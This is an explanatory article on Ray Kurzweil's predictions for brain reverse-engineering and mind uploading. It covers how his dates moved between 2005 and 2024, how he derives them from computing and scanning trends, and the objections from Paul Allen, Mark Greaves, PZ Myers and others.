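# Ray Kurzweil's predictions for brain reverse-engineering and mind uploading

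## What Kurzweil predicted, and how the dates have moved

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor who built early systems for text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesis, and now works at Google as a principal researcher. He also publishes predictions of when technologies will arrive. His best-known prediction is the "Singularity", a merger of human and artificial intelligence that he expects around 2045.

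Two forecasts on the way to that merger concern the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain by about 2029, and that by the end of the 2030s they would be able to copy a particular person's mind into a computer. Brain reverse-engineering means working out how the brain's parts and regions process information, well enough to build models that do the same. Copying a mind, called uploading or mind uploading, means scanning a person's brain and running the result on a computer, with that person's memory, skills and personality preserved. Kurzweil returned to these forecasts in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), with some of the dates changed.

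### Neurons, scans and copies

The brain consists largely of neurons, which pass electrical signals along their branches, and supporting cells. Where a branch of one neuron meets another neuron, there is usually a synapse, a tiny junction where the first cell releases chemicals called neurotransmitters. These make the second cell more or less likely to send its own signal. Kurzweil uses round figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience, and most neuroscientists think memories and skills depend heavily on these changes.

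Ordinary brain scans do not come near this level of detail. A typical hospital MRI has a scanning resolution, the smallest detail it can separate, of about a millimetre, and a cube of brain tissue that wide can hold tens of thousands of neurons. The scan records anatomy or, in functional MRI, the changes in blood flow that accompany activity. Electron microscopes can resolve single synapses, but only in dead tissue cut into very thin slices.

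Kurzweil's *Live forever, uploading the human brain, closer than you think*, a *Psychology Today* article published before the 2005 book, described a whole-body scan that showed every bone and muscle. The scan did not show the connections between neurons, the synapses or the neurotransmitter concentrations, which he takes to hold a person's individuality. He noted that scanners already captured neural features well when they were very close to the source, so he proposed shrinking the scanner and sending it inside the brain. He predicted that within 30 years, billions of nanobots (hypothetical robots the size of a blood cell or smaller) would pass through every capillary of the brain and record what they found.

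How good such a record must be depends heavily on its purpose. Understanding brains in general requires knowing the design they all share, and that understanding can be tested with a functional simulation, which models what a brain region does without copying each neuron and connection. To upload a particular person, the record must also include the details that make that person's brain unique. Kurzweil has illustrated the difference with musical ability, which in humans ranges from a man whistling to Mozart. A machine meant to pass for human can fall anywhere in that range, but an upload must match the ability of the person uploaded. In 2005 he estimated that uploading would require a thousand times as much computing power as a functional simulation.

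Philosophers use "uploading" for a range of procedures, which Bamford and Danaher describe as attempts to copy information about a person and reproduce it in a synthetic medium, such as a robot or a digital computer. The proposals differ in which information they try to capture and how they transfer it. All of them rely on technology that doesn't yet exist, and Kurzweil's is unusual mainly because it includes a timetable.

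### The forecasts of 2005

The timetable begins with the nanobots, which Kurzweil expected in the 2020s. Billions of them would travel through the capillaries and observe a whole working brain in real time, without surgery. He wrote that the technology to scan the brain in the finer detail that uploading requires would be available by the late 2020s. These scanning advances and the growth he foresaw in computing made him confident that researchers would have the tools to model and simulate the entire brain in that decade.

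Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people who exchange written messages with it cannot tell it from a human being. In the questions and answers that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave a similar but less exact date, saying that machine intelligence would match human intelligence "within a quarter century".

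In 2005 Kurzweil also proposed that a functional simulation of human intelligence which passed the Turing test would confirm that neuroscientists had understood the brain's principles of operation. This holds only if the machine works on principles taken from the brain, because a program that learned to converse some other way could pass without confirming any theory of the brain. Kurzweil expected the machines of the 2020s to be hybrids, combining what researchers had learned from the brain with other AI methods, so it was never quite clear how much a pass would prove about neurons.

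Kurzweil predicted that the prerequisites for uploading would be met in the early 2030s, when about a thousand dollars would buy enough computing power and memory, and scans would be detailed enough. He expected the computing needed for a functional simulation roughly a decade earlier.

Kurzweil argued that reverse-engineering the brain has to come before uploading. He conceded that one could in theory copy a brain detail by detail without knowing how it works, but he thought this unlikely to succeed because one has to know what to scan for. In some neurons the overall concentration of a neurotransmitter may matter, and in others its position, such as whether it sits near a particular ion channel (a pore through which charged atoms enter or leave the cell). He gave the example of memory, which researchers were just then connecting with the position of one kind of molecule in the synapse and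 the shape of another. If reverse-engineering is late, then uploading should be late as well.

Understanding the brain would also reduce the work of uploading it. Kurzweil guessed that an upload could use standard modules for basic functions, such as processing signals from the senses, and that only the regions responsible for individual personality and skills would need to be captured in the finest detail. He was less concerned about capturing the rest of the body. Hormones influence the mind, but he argued that their overall level is what matters, and that recording it takes little information compared with recording the brain's wiring.

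Kurzweil predicted that successful uploading would follow by the end of the 2030s. This allowed several years after the prerequisites were met to refine the technique, and he called the date "a conservative projection". Because he presented it as a cautious estimate, even a short delay beyond it is significant.

### How to tell whether an upload has worked

Kurzweil's criterion for a successful upload is a personalised Turing test, which he called a "Ray Kurzweil" or "Jane Smith" Turing test. The upload passes if a human judge who interacts with it cannot tell it from the original person.

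Kurzweil saw complications in choosing the judges. He expected that by the time anyone claimed to have made an upload, machines would have passed the ordinary Turing test years earlier and many people would have enhanced their own brains. He left open whether a machine of human-level intelligence or an enhanced human should be allowed to judge, and remarked that unenhanced humans might by then be hard to find.

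Another difficulty is that a scan takes time and the brain changes during it, so the result would mix the person's states from slightly different moments. Kurzweil did not think this mattered. He reasoned that people still recognise a friend after weeks apart, although the friend's brain has changed, so an upload accurate to within a few minutes of natural change should be good enough for any purpose.

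Kurzweil also responded to the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's remark that describing a capability is different from having it, much as a photograph of a woman is different from the woman. He agreed that a scan is just a description, like a program stored on a disk. In his view, an upload exists only once the program is running and its parts interact with one another and with the world as they did in the original.

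The test measures behaviour, so the result depends a lot on how well the judge knows Jane Smith and how long they talk. It also cannot show whether the upload is Jane Smith or a new person who resembles her. Kurzweil acknowledged this too, and it is partly why he distinguishes two ways of uploading.

### Sudden and gradual uploading

Kurzweil expected sudden uploading, in which a brain is scanned and a copy is built and switched on, but he thought a gradual route would do more to change human life. He predicted that in the 2020s nanobots would start to add nonbiological intelligence to living brains. They would first help with routine work, such as handling signals from the senses and storing memories, and later with learning skills, recognising patterns and reasoning. During the 2030s this added part would come to do most of a person's thinking, and a decade later it would be billions of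 times more capable than the biological part, which would then hardly matter. The person would in effect have been uploaded without noticing any transfer.

Kurzweil thinks gradual replacement preserves the person because an old Ray and a new Ray never exist at the same time, so nobody is left who could object that the other is a copy. He adds that bodies replace their own molecules within weeks but keep the same pattern of organisation, which makes gradual replacement look like a continuation of ordinary life.

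He has been less certain of this than the 2005 passage suggests. Kurzweil's *celebrating* (2020), a set of essays that he selected for the book's fifteenth anniversary, includes one on personal identity. He argues there that if somebody scanned and copied him in his sleep, he would wake up unaware of the copy, so the copy cannot be him. Copying him and then destroying the original would therefore be the end of him. But gradual replacement leads to the same final state, a new Ray and no old one, so by the same reasoning it should also be the end of him. Natural processes are already replacing him all the time, so he would be constantly giving way to someone else who merely resembles him. He does not resolve the puzzle. The 2024 book returns to it, according to Wink's notes on *The Singularity is Nearer*, which describe a discussion of "You 2", a digital copy that takes over more and more of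 a brain, and of the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced one by one.

### What he has said since

For several years the forecasts barely changed. In August 2010 Kurzweil again said that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, or by about 2030. Another of the anniversary essays goes further, predicting a complete map of the brain and mathematical models of every region "within 30 years". The essay reappeared in 2020, but it refers to 2010 as in the future, so the thirty years evidently run from the early 2000s and don't indicate a delay until 2050. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he still gave 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity.

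The 2024 book keeps both dates. Kurzweil writes that he has predicted since *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he mentions a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than the usual ones. Although the year is the same, the prediction is now about artificial intelligence. A pass was once supposed to confirm a theory of the brain, but Kurzweil now takes it as evidence that an AI has mastered human language and common sense, and he counts large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini as steps towards it.

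In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that nanobots would enter the brain in the 2020s. By the middle of the 2010s he had moved the date to the 2030s, as Noema's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* reported. He gave the later date again in a 2024 TED talk quoted by NAB Amplify, saying that nanobots would connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Noema that even the 2030s were premature. A nanobot would need a power source, and it would have to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies and avoid harming the proteins and sugars in the tiny spaces between brain cells.

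As a result, both steps of the gradual route now fall in the 2030s. Kurzweil had expected augmentation to begin in the 2020s and overtake the biological brain in the 2030s. He still expects the nonbiological part to supply thousands of times more capacity than the biological part once the brain is connected to the cloud.

Kurzweil no longer predicts sudden uploading in the 2030s. Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a list of key points from the book for people interested in life extension, gives the "early 2040s" as the date when nanobots will enter a living person's brain and copy all the data that form memory and personality. ICNS's *Ray Kurzweil. The Singularity is Nearer (when we merge with AI)*, a review that is hostile to much of the book, also has nanobots copying a brain's data by the 2040s, with a complete replica of the person's mind to follow. Kurzweil has therefore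 postponed the forecast by a few years from a date he once called conservative.

The copy now also has a more practical purpose, as a backup. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) describes the possibility of restoring a person from the cloud into a newly made body after a fatal accident. Kurzweil distinguishes this from what he calls "replicants", avatars with the appearance, behaviour and memories of someone who has died. Live Forever Club explains that replicant technology would combine surviving data with DNA, so a replicant could be made without scanning a living brain.

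Kurzweil's date for detailed brain simulation also seems to have moved later, although the comparison is rougher. In 2005 he expected the tools for simulating the entire brain in the 2020s. According to Live Forever Club, he predicts in the 2024 book that computers will be able to simulate brains in all the ways people might care about "within the next two decades or so", which could mean the mid-2040s. He may now have a more demanding kind of simulation in mind. ICNS lists five levels from the book: one that reproduces only function, one that copies the connections between groups of neurons, and three that go down to cells, the molecules inside them, and quantum effects. The more detailed levels belong to whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's activity from its detailed structure. Kurzweil thinks the quantum level is unnecessary and out of reach this century.

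His statements in 2026 have mostly concerned merging with machines. A Hungarian report from September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, says he still holds to 2029 and to a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045. That month he also became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian company that hopes to link brains and computers with nanoparticles inhaled through the nose. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, quotes him as ultimately wanting to merge the smartphone with the brain. Subsense (2026) connects the appointment with his 2003 remark that nanobots would extend the brain better than surgical implants. The company is still doing laboratory work and experiments on mice, and its particles would need magnetic coils in a cap to control them. All this belongs to the gradual route,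 and neither Oreskovic nor the company mentions a new date for copying a mind.

| Forecast | Date given in 2005 | Date given in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobots working inside the brain | 2020s | 2030s |
| A machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | By 2029 |
| Nonbiological part of a person's intelligence predominates | 2030s | 2030s |
| Copying a living person's mind | End of the 2030s | Early 2040s |
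| The Singularity | 2045 | Around 2045 |

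## How Kurzweil derives the dates

Kurzweil estimates how much computing a human brain does, then extrapolates from past prices to estimate when a thousand dollars will buy that much. This gives him a date for the hardware. To date reverse-engineering and uploading, he also has to show that scanners will be good enough by then and that researchers will understand what the scanners record. He makes this case in chapters 3 and 4 of the 2005 book, based on a general thesis about technology from chapter 2.

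### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's thesis, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, is that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous chips, so better chips make the next improvement easier.

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because they expect progress to continue at its present speed. One of his examples is the sequencing of the human genome. In 1990, he writes, biochemists had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome, so they expected the whole genome to take a century or more. But if output doubles every year, a job of that size is finished in the fourteenth year. The project was complete by 2003.

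The book's appendix puts the law into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, which Kurzweil calls price-performance, and let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, so W grows exponentially as W = W₀e^(ct). Kurzweil adds that the resources spent on computing also grow exponentially. This makes the growth rate itself rise over time, giving a double exponential, W = W₀ exp(ae^(bt)), where a and b are constants.

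Kurzweil supports the equations with data on 49 calculating machines and computers from the twentieth century. He calculates that price-performance doubled every three years at the start of the century, every two years in the middle and every year by the early 2000s. The trend continued through the changes from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that each technology reaches a limit, but he argues that engineers then move to another. He expected flat chips to stop shrinking before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace them.

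The equations give exponential growth only if their assumptions hold. If new knowledge becomes harder to find as it accumulates, W will grow more slowly. The historical data are the main reason to think this hasn't happened in computing, but they are much weaker evidence about neuroscience.

The annual doubling is also partly a matter of judgement. Kurzweil's figures show the number of transistors in Intel processors doubling every two years and processor performance every 1.8 years. When he compares a computer he used at MIT in 1967 with one he used in 2004, he gets 24 doublings in 37 years, or one every 18.5 months. He argues that including improvements in memory, storage, communication and software shortens the doubling time. That seems reasonable, but it is hard to say by how much.

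Kurzweil uses the same law in his 2024 book, with newer data. He writes that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and he expects the trend to continue after transistors stop shrinking.

### How much computing a brain needs

Kurzweil measures computing power in calculations per second (cps). He estimates how much a functional simulation of the brain would need by starting with parts that researchers had already modelled, working out how much computing is needed to do the same job, and scaling that figure up to the whole brain.

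The roboticist Hans Moravec made such an estimate for the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that captures images and begins to process them. He calculated that the retina performs about ten million detections of edges and movement per second. From his experience with robot vision, he judged that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second in total. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the neurons that make these detections, so scaling up by weight gives roughly 100 trillion (10¹⁴) calculations per second for the whole brain.

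Lloyd Watts, who built software models of human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second (cps). Part of the task is measuring the difference between the times at which a sound reaches each ear. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so multiplying by a thousand gives about 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain.

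Kurzweil's third source is a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation required about 10⁸ cps, or 10,000 cps per neuron. At that rate, the brain's 10¹¹ neurons would require 10¹⁵ cps. Kurzweil raises the figure to 10¹⁶ to be cautious, because brain reverse-engineering was still at an early stage.

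Kurzweil takes the similarity of the three results as support for the method. It is some support, but all three calculations assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing, for its size, as the part sampled. Two of the samples come from sight and hearing, and the third is the cerebellum, which repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. None involves language or planning. If those abilities need much more computing per neuron, all three estimates are too low, even though they agree. Rounding up to 10¹⁶ allows for estimates that are ten to a hundred times too low.

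Kurzweil also argues that the total should be fairly low because an organ's function can be much simpler than the processes in its cells. Engineers were already testing implants that regulate insulin as a pancreas does, by measuring glucose and releasing insulin, without simulating any pancreatic cells. He thinks the same is true of brain regions.

His estimate of human memory is rougher. He assumes that an expert knows about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge in a field, such as the board positions familiar to a chess master, and that these are about 1 percent of everything the person knows. He assigns each chunk a million bits, a figure from his own work on pattern recognition, for a total of 10¹³ bits.

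For uploading, Kurzweil counts connections instead. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. A connection takes about five milliseconds to reset, so it can act up to 200 times a second, and the whole brain can perform about 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second. Simulations of single neurons suggested that each event takes about 1,000 calculations to reproduce, which brings the total to 10¹⁹ cps. For memory, he allows 10⁴ bits per connection to record the wiring and the neurotransmitter concentrations, or 10¹⁸ bits in all.

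Kurzweil describes 10¹⁹ cps as an upper bound. The figure is generous in assuming that every connection always works at full speed, but it also assumes that 1,000 calculations are enough to capture everything relevant that happens at a synapse. If an upload had to track individual molecules, as some of the memory research he cites might suggest, the requirement could be far higher.

### When a thousand dollars will buy it

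Personal computers in 2005 provided a little over 10⁹ cps. Kurzweil's chart shows them reaching 10¹⁶ cps by 2025, but he gives two reasons to expect equivalent capacity by about 2020. Chips designed for one kind of repetitive calculation can deliver up to a thousand times as much computing for the money, and computers on the internet are idle most of the time, so their owners could share the unused capacity.

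These two additions, special chips and borrowed internet computing, matter more for uploading. In chapter 4, Kurzweil writes that 10¹⁹ cps will cost a thousand dollars in the early 2030s. In chapter 3, however, he expects a thousand dollars to buy only about 10¹⁷ cps at that time, or probably 10²⁰ with the additions. Without them, a thousand-dollar computer would be a hundred times too slow. At one doubling a year, it would take almost seven more years to reach 10¹⁹ cps, which moves the hardware to the late 2030s, when Kurzweil already expects uploading to succeed.

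Special chips are a more convincing option than borrowed computing. Simulating a brain means doing similar calculations for trillions of synapses, and such chips do that kind of work well. Borrowed computing cannot help everyone at once, because somebody else has paid for each idle machine.

The appendix offers another way to reach 10¹⁹ cps, without any special chips. Kurzweil fits a curve there that reaches 10¹⁶ cps for a thousand dollars in 2023, and continuing it gives 10¹⁹ in about 2031 because the doublings keep getting faster. This is roughly a hundred times the 10¹⁷ he gives in chapter 3 for the same period, so the book contains two quite different price forecasts.

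Memory is a further problem. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹³ bits by around 2018. An upload needs 100,000 times as much, which takes about 17 more doublings. At the rate he reports for memory chips, one doubling every year and a half, a thousand dollars would not buy enough until about 2043. Even with a doubling every year, it would take until 2035, although cheaper forms of storage might work for part of the data.

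None of this invalidates the forecast, because the first upload would not have to be cheap. Price affects how many people could be uploaded much more than whether anyone could be. A laboratory with a million dollars could buy a thousand times as much computing as a person with a thousand dollars, and Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ cps early in the 2010s, about a decade before personal computers.

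Kurzweil uses the same trend to date the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ cps, his figure for ten billion human brains, and the computers produced in a year to have a billion times that capacity. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, finds it unclear why a billionfold advantage should be the threshold. Kurzweil predicted that machines would match humanity's combined computing power in the early 2030s, which might seem disruptive enough to be the threshold.

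He also argues that the date is not very sensitive to his estimate of the brain. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing than he thinks, the Singularity comes only about eight years later. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, and Kurzweil gets eight years instead of ten because he expects the doublings to speed up. The delays are longer if they don't:

| Error in the brain estimate | Delay according to Kurzweil | Delay at one doubling a year | Delay at one doubling every 18.5 months |
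|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand times | 8 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| A million times | 15 years | 20 years | 31 years |
| A billion times | 21 years | 30 years | 46 years |

The general point still holds, because even a very large error in the brain estimate shifts the date by decades rather than centuries. However, it applies only to computing. A mistake about how soon scanners can image synapses, or how soon neuroscientists can interpret them, does not shrink in the same way.

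### Scanning from outside the skull

Kurzweil claims a similar trend for brain scanning. He writes that the resolution of noninvasive scanners, which work from outside the skull, doubles about every twelve months "per unit volume", meaning that the smallest cube of tissue a scanner can distinguish halves in volume each year. The cube's width shrinks by only about a fifth each year, so it takes three years to halve.

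Following the thinnest branches of neurons and identifying their synapses requires a resolution of around 10 nanometres. If a scanner in 2005 could resolve details one millimetre across, its resolution would have to become 100,000 times finer. The smallest volume it could resolve would then have to shrink by a factor of 100,000 in each of three dimensions, or 10¹⁵ in total. That takes about 50 halvings, so at one a year the scanner would be ready in about 2055.

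A less demanding target would be 200 nanometres, which Kurzweil describes as approaching the resolution needed for full reverse-engineering. Getting there from one millimetre would take 37 doublings, which the trend would complete in about 2042. So even if the trend is exactly as he claims, scanning from outside the brain would come too late for reverse-engineering by 2029 and for uploading in the 2030s.

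Some methods were already much sharper in 2005, but they could not scan a whole living human brain. A machine at Texas A&M University could image an entire mouse brain, cut into slices, at a resolution of 250 nanometres in a month. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania were developing a camera to record individual neurons as they fired, but it required exposing the surface of the brain, and even the planned version would record only to a depth of 150 microns (0.15 millimetres). Kurzweil proposed bringing this sort of close-up instrument to every part of the brain.

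### How the nanobots would work

Kurzweil's nanobots would be at most seven or eight microns across. As they moved through the capillaries, they would communicate by radio with one another and with computers that assemble the data. Almost every neuron lies within two or three cell-widths of a capillary, so the nanobots could scan from close range.

The main obstacle Kurzweil discusses is the blood-brain barrier. The cells lining the brain's capillaries are packed so tightly that they keep most substances in the blood away from the neurons. A nanobot less than 20 nanometres wide could slip through, but that is only about a hundred carbon atoms across and leaves little room for machinery. Kurzweil preferred to keep the robot in the capillary and have it extend an arm through the barrier, less than 20 nanometres thick and with a reach of about 50 microns. The nanotechnology researcher Robert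 Freitas had analysed such an arm and considered it feasible.

Alternatively, the nanobots could stay in the blood and scan through the capillary wall. This would require a miniature version of the Pennsylvania camera, whose planned range of 150 microns is more than enough. Or some nanobots could send signals and others receive them, so computers could work out the structure of the tissue in between. Freitas also proposed that a nanobot could break through the barrier and repair the hole behind it. Other options were to open the barrier briefly with drugs, as cancer researchers were trying to do, or to inject the nanobots past it.

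These proposals describe what a nanobot would do, but they give little basis for a date. Kurzweil points to four conferences on medical devices the size of blood cells, to the falling cost of computing, and to a trend in which technology shrinks by a factor of four in each dimension per decade. At that rate, a robot one millimetre wide in 2005 would reach the size of a blood cell around 2040. That calculation is not a proper forecast either, because many components were already far smaller than a millimetre. But making small parts is different from combining a power supply, a sensor, a radio and a means of steering in a machine that works inside a person. Kurzweil calls his expectation of nanobots in the 2020s conservative, but no curve in the book tracks progress on combining these parts.

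Much of Kurzweil's timetable therefore depends on nanobots. He relies on them for the scans that uploading requires. He also relies on them to let researchers watch a whole brain at work, which is part of his case for reverse-engineering the brain by 2029.

### From scans to working models

Kurzweil compares neuroscience to studying an unfamiliar computer. With magnetic sensors around the case, an engineer could tell that one circuit board becomes active whenever the machine updates a database, but not how the board works. To learn that, the engineer has to place probes on particular points in the circuit and follow the signals. Kurzweil thought brain scanners were still like the magnetic sensors, and that nanobots would be the probes.

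Kurzweil expects understanding to follow quickly once researchers have such probes. They will need to record only enough of a region's connections to find the basic pattern. A region may have billions of neurons but only a limited number of types, and neuroscientists can study each type separately. Kurzweil adds that the genome contains too little information to specify a hopelessly complicated brain, an argument his critics dispute. He also expects models to become simpler at higher levels. The physics of one transistor is complicated, but a few formulas can describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers.

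Watts's work is Kurzweil's best evidence that brain regions can be modeled. Watts combined studies of particular neuron types with information about their connections to produce software that identifies and locates sounds in real time. Kurzweil concludes that working models appear soon after the necessary data, and that better scanners will let researchers model all of the brain's several hundred regions. However, success with hearing may be weak evidence about regions whose task is still unclear, because in hearing the input is a known sound and scientists can check the output.

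If nanobots arrived during the 2020s, researchers would have less than ten years to collect the data, model the remaining regions and make them work together by 2029. Kurzweil places uploading after this work because he thinks researchers must first know which details to copy.

Kurzweil allows about ten years for this software, from affordable hardware in about 2020 to the Turing test in 2029. He does not derive this interval the way he derives the hardware date. He says that scanning resolution and the databases of brain scans and models double about every year, and that modelling keeps up with the data. But growth in a database does not necessarily bring an equal growth in understanding. AI Impacts similarly objects that, although his argument implies that software will develop fast in some sense, he never measures its progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. It is therefore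 unclear whether the software would be ready in time, even if all the computing forecasts came true.

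## Paul Allen's complexity brake and other objections, with Kurzweil's replies

Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who later founded a brain research institute in Seattle, thought the software would take far longer than Kurzweil allows. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued this in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They accepted that machines may one day match human intelligence, but disputed Kurzweil's date because they thought the timing depended on scientific discoveries that nobody can schedule.

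They argue against a Singularity in 2045, but their objection applies at least as strongly to Kurzweil's brain forecasts, which have earlier dates and depend more directly on neuroscience.

### Why Allen and Greaves expected slow progress

Allen and Greaves point out that the law of accelerating returns is a claim that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a law of physics, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They argue that faster computers alone will not make today's software intelligent. They think writing the better software needed requires a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.

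AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists three possible ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves think none of these is likely to succeed by 2045.

Understanding the brain by then would require neuroscience to speed up enormously, and they see no sign of this. They describe discovery as slow laboratory work with occasional, unpredictable insights. Their examples include long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse after repeated use), the cortex's arrangement in columns, and the brain's ability to reorganise itself. Such discoveries make researchers revise what they thought was settled, so progress does not follow a smooth curve.

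They also think that understanding the brain gets harder as researchers learn more, which they call the complexity brake. A computer chip repeats a few elements billions of times, but they argue that evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually. Closer study therefore keeps revealing more variation, and researchers need more specialised knowledge to describe it. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling suggests that the same pattern holds for cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that a new theory sometimes reverses the trend, as Newton's did by simplifying a world that had seemed hopelessly complex.

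Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes a related estimate by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. He used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to estimate that tracing the interactions among the two million neurons of a visual cortex would take about 10 million years. Engineers group the parts of a circuit into modules, and if the brain is similarly modular, researchers can study each module separately and ignore most of the possible interactions, so Koch did not conclude that the brain is beyond understanding. The strength of the complexity brake therefore depends a lot on how modular the brain is, which was an open question in 2011.

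Allen and Greaves argue that duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem. In a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compare it to simulating a bird. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. Similarly, using a map of neurons and connections to simulate a brain also requires knowing how the neurons behave, how their connections change and what they do for the animal.

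The remaining approach is to build intelligence from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered the AI programs of 2011 too brittle for this, since a program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in any other game. They expected AI to need new theories as much as neuroscience did, and thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

The argument does more to show that Kurzweil has not established his dates than to establish later ones. AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves call progress slow and say it has far to go, but measure neither its speed nor the distance left, so nobody can tell whether it will reach a given point by 2045. AI Impacts finds much the same fault in Kurzweil's treatment of software.

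### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied a week later in the same magazine with *Kurzweil responds*. He complains that Allen seems not to have read his 2005 book, because Allen's article cites only a 2001 essay. Kurzweil had written the book largely to answer such objections, including the claim that software does not keep up with hardware.

Kurzweil agrees that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics, but compares it to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict where a single gas molecule will go, yet the gas as a whole behaves predictably. He argues that individual technology projects are similarly unpredictable, but price-performance follows a regular curve. The analogy shows how unpredictable projects could produce a smooth trend, but not why the trend should last. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, whereas the case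 for Kurzweil's law consists mostly of past data.

Allen objects that laws like Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns work until they don't. Kurzweil replies that Allen confuses one technology with the whole trend, which continued when engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. This is a good answer for computing, where both technologies can be measured in calculations per dollar. Neuroscience has no similar measure of understanding, so it is unclear what the equivalent trend would be.

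Other critics had objected to Kurzweil's use of trends. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, shares many of Kurzweil's values but doubts that so many exponential curves will continue until they meet physical limits. The biologist PZ Myers complained in 2010 that Kurzweil's only reason for giving a date for understanding the brain was exponential growth.

Kurzweil gives more specific evidence on software, citing a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. Software can clearly improve as fast as hardware, but in this case mathematicians already knew exactly what the program had to compute. In 2011 nobody knew exactly what most brain regions compute, and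 Allen and Greaves think finding out will be slow.

On duplication, Kurzweil says Allen misdescribes his plan. He wants researchers to study each type of neuron in detail, find out how the brain's modules connect, and use the resulting methods to build better AI, rather than simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. This answers the comparison with birds, at least for brain reverse-engineering, but in making this reply Kurzweil accepts that researchers need to know what the parts do. He takes the same view of uploading, so if the complexity brake is real, it delays both of his forecasts.

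Kurzweil's argument about AI was stronger. He pointed to Watson, the IBM program that had beaten two *Jeopardy!* champions in February 2011 and drew much of its knowledge from ordinary text. Progress in AI since then has supported his argument, but it strengthens his forecast for the Turing test much more than his forecast for reverse-engineering the brain.

Kurzweil therefore answers the premise about hardware and much of the premise about AI, but he does not show that understanding of the brain grows exponentially. On that point he relies mainly on an argument that the brain is simpler than it looks.

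### What the genome says about the brain's complexity

The human genome has about three billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome takes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and Kurzweil estimates that compression would reduce it to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than some ordinary software. Since the genome contains the brain's initial design, he concludes that the design cannot be more complicated than that.

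In 2011 Kurzweil used this argument against Allen and Greaves. He argued that if every circuit in the brain had its own design, describing them all would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold. He concluded that the design must be highly redundant. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognition mechanisms, and pointed to the repetitive wiring of the cerebellum.

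The arithmetic supports Kurzweil on this. In an August 2010 talk, he estimated the compressed genome at 50 million bytes and assigned half of it to the brain. That is 200 million bits for 100 trillion connections, or one bit for every 500,000 connections. Genes therefore cannot specify each connection individually and must instead specify repeating patterns or rules that neurons follow to form connections.

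Press reports of that talk started a dispute with Myers, who teaches at the University of Minnesota, Morris. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers argued that the genome contains the means to make proteins and switch genes on and off, not a design for the brain. The brain takes shape during development as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, which adds information not in the DNA. Getting from the sequence to a brain would mean working out how thousands of proteins fold and interact in growing tissue, which biologists could not do.

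Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its genome. He was estimating the complexity of its design, in answer to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He also corrected the reported timeline from one decade to two. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, dismissed the correction because he had said from the start that the exact date made no difference. He added that every neuron is unique and that the genome does not specify the differences.

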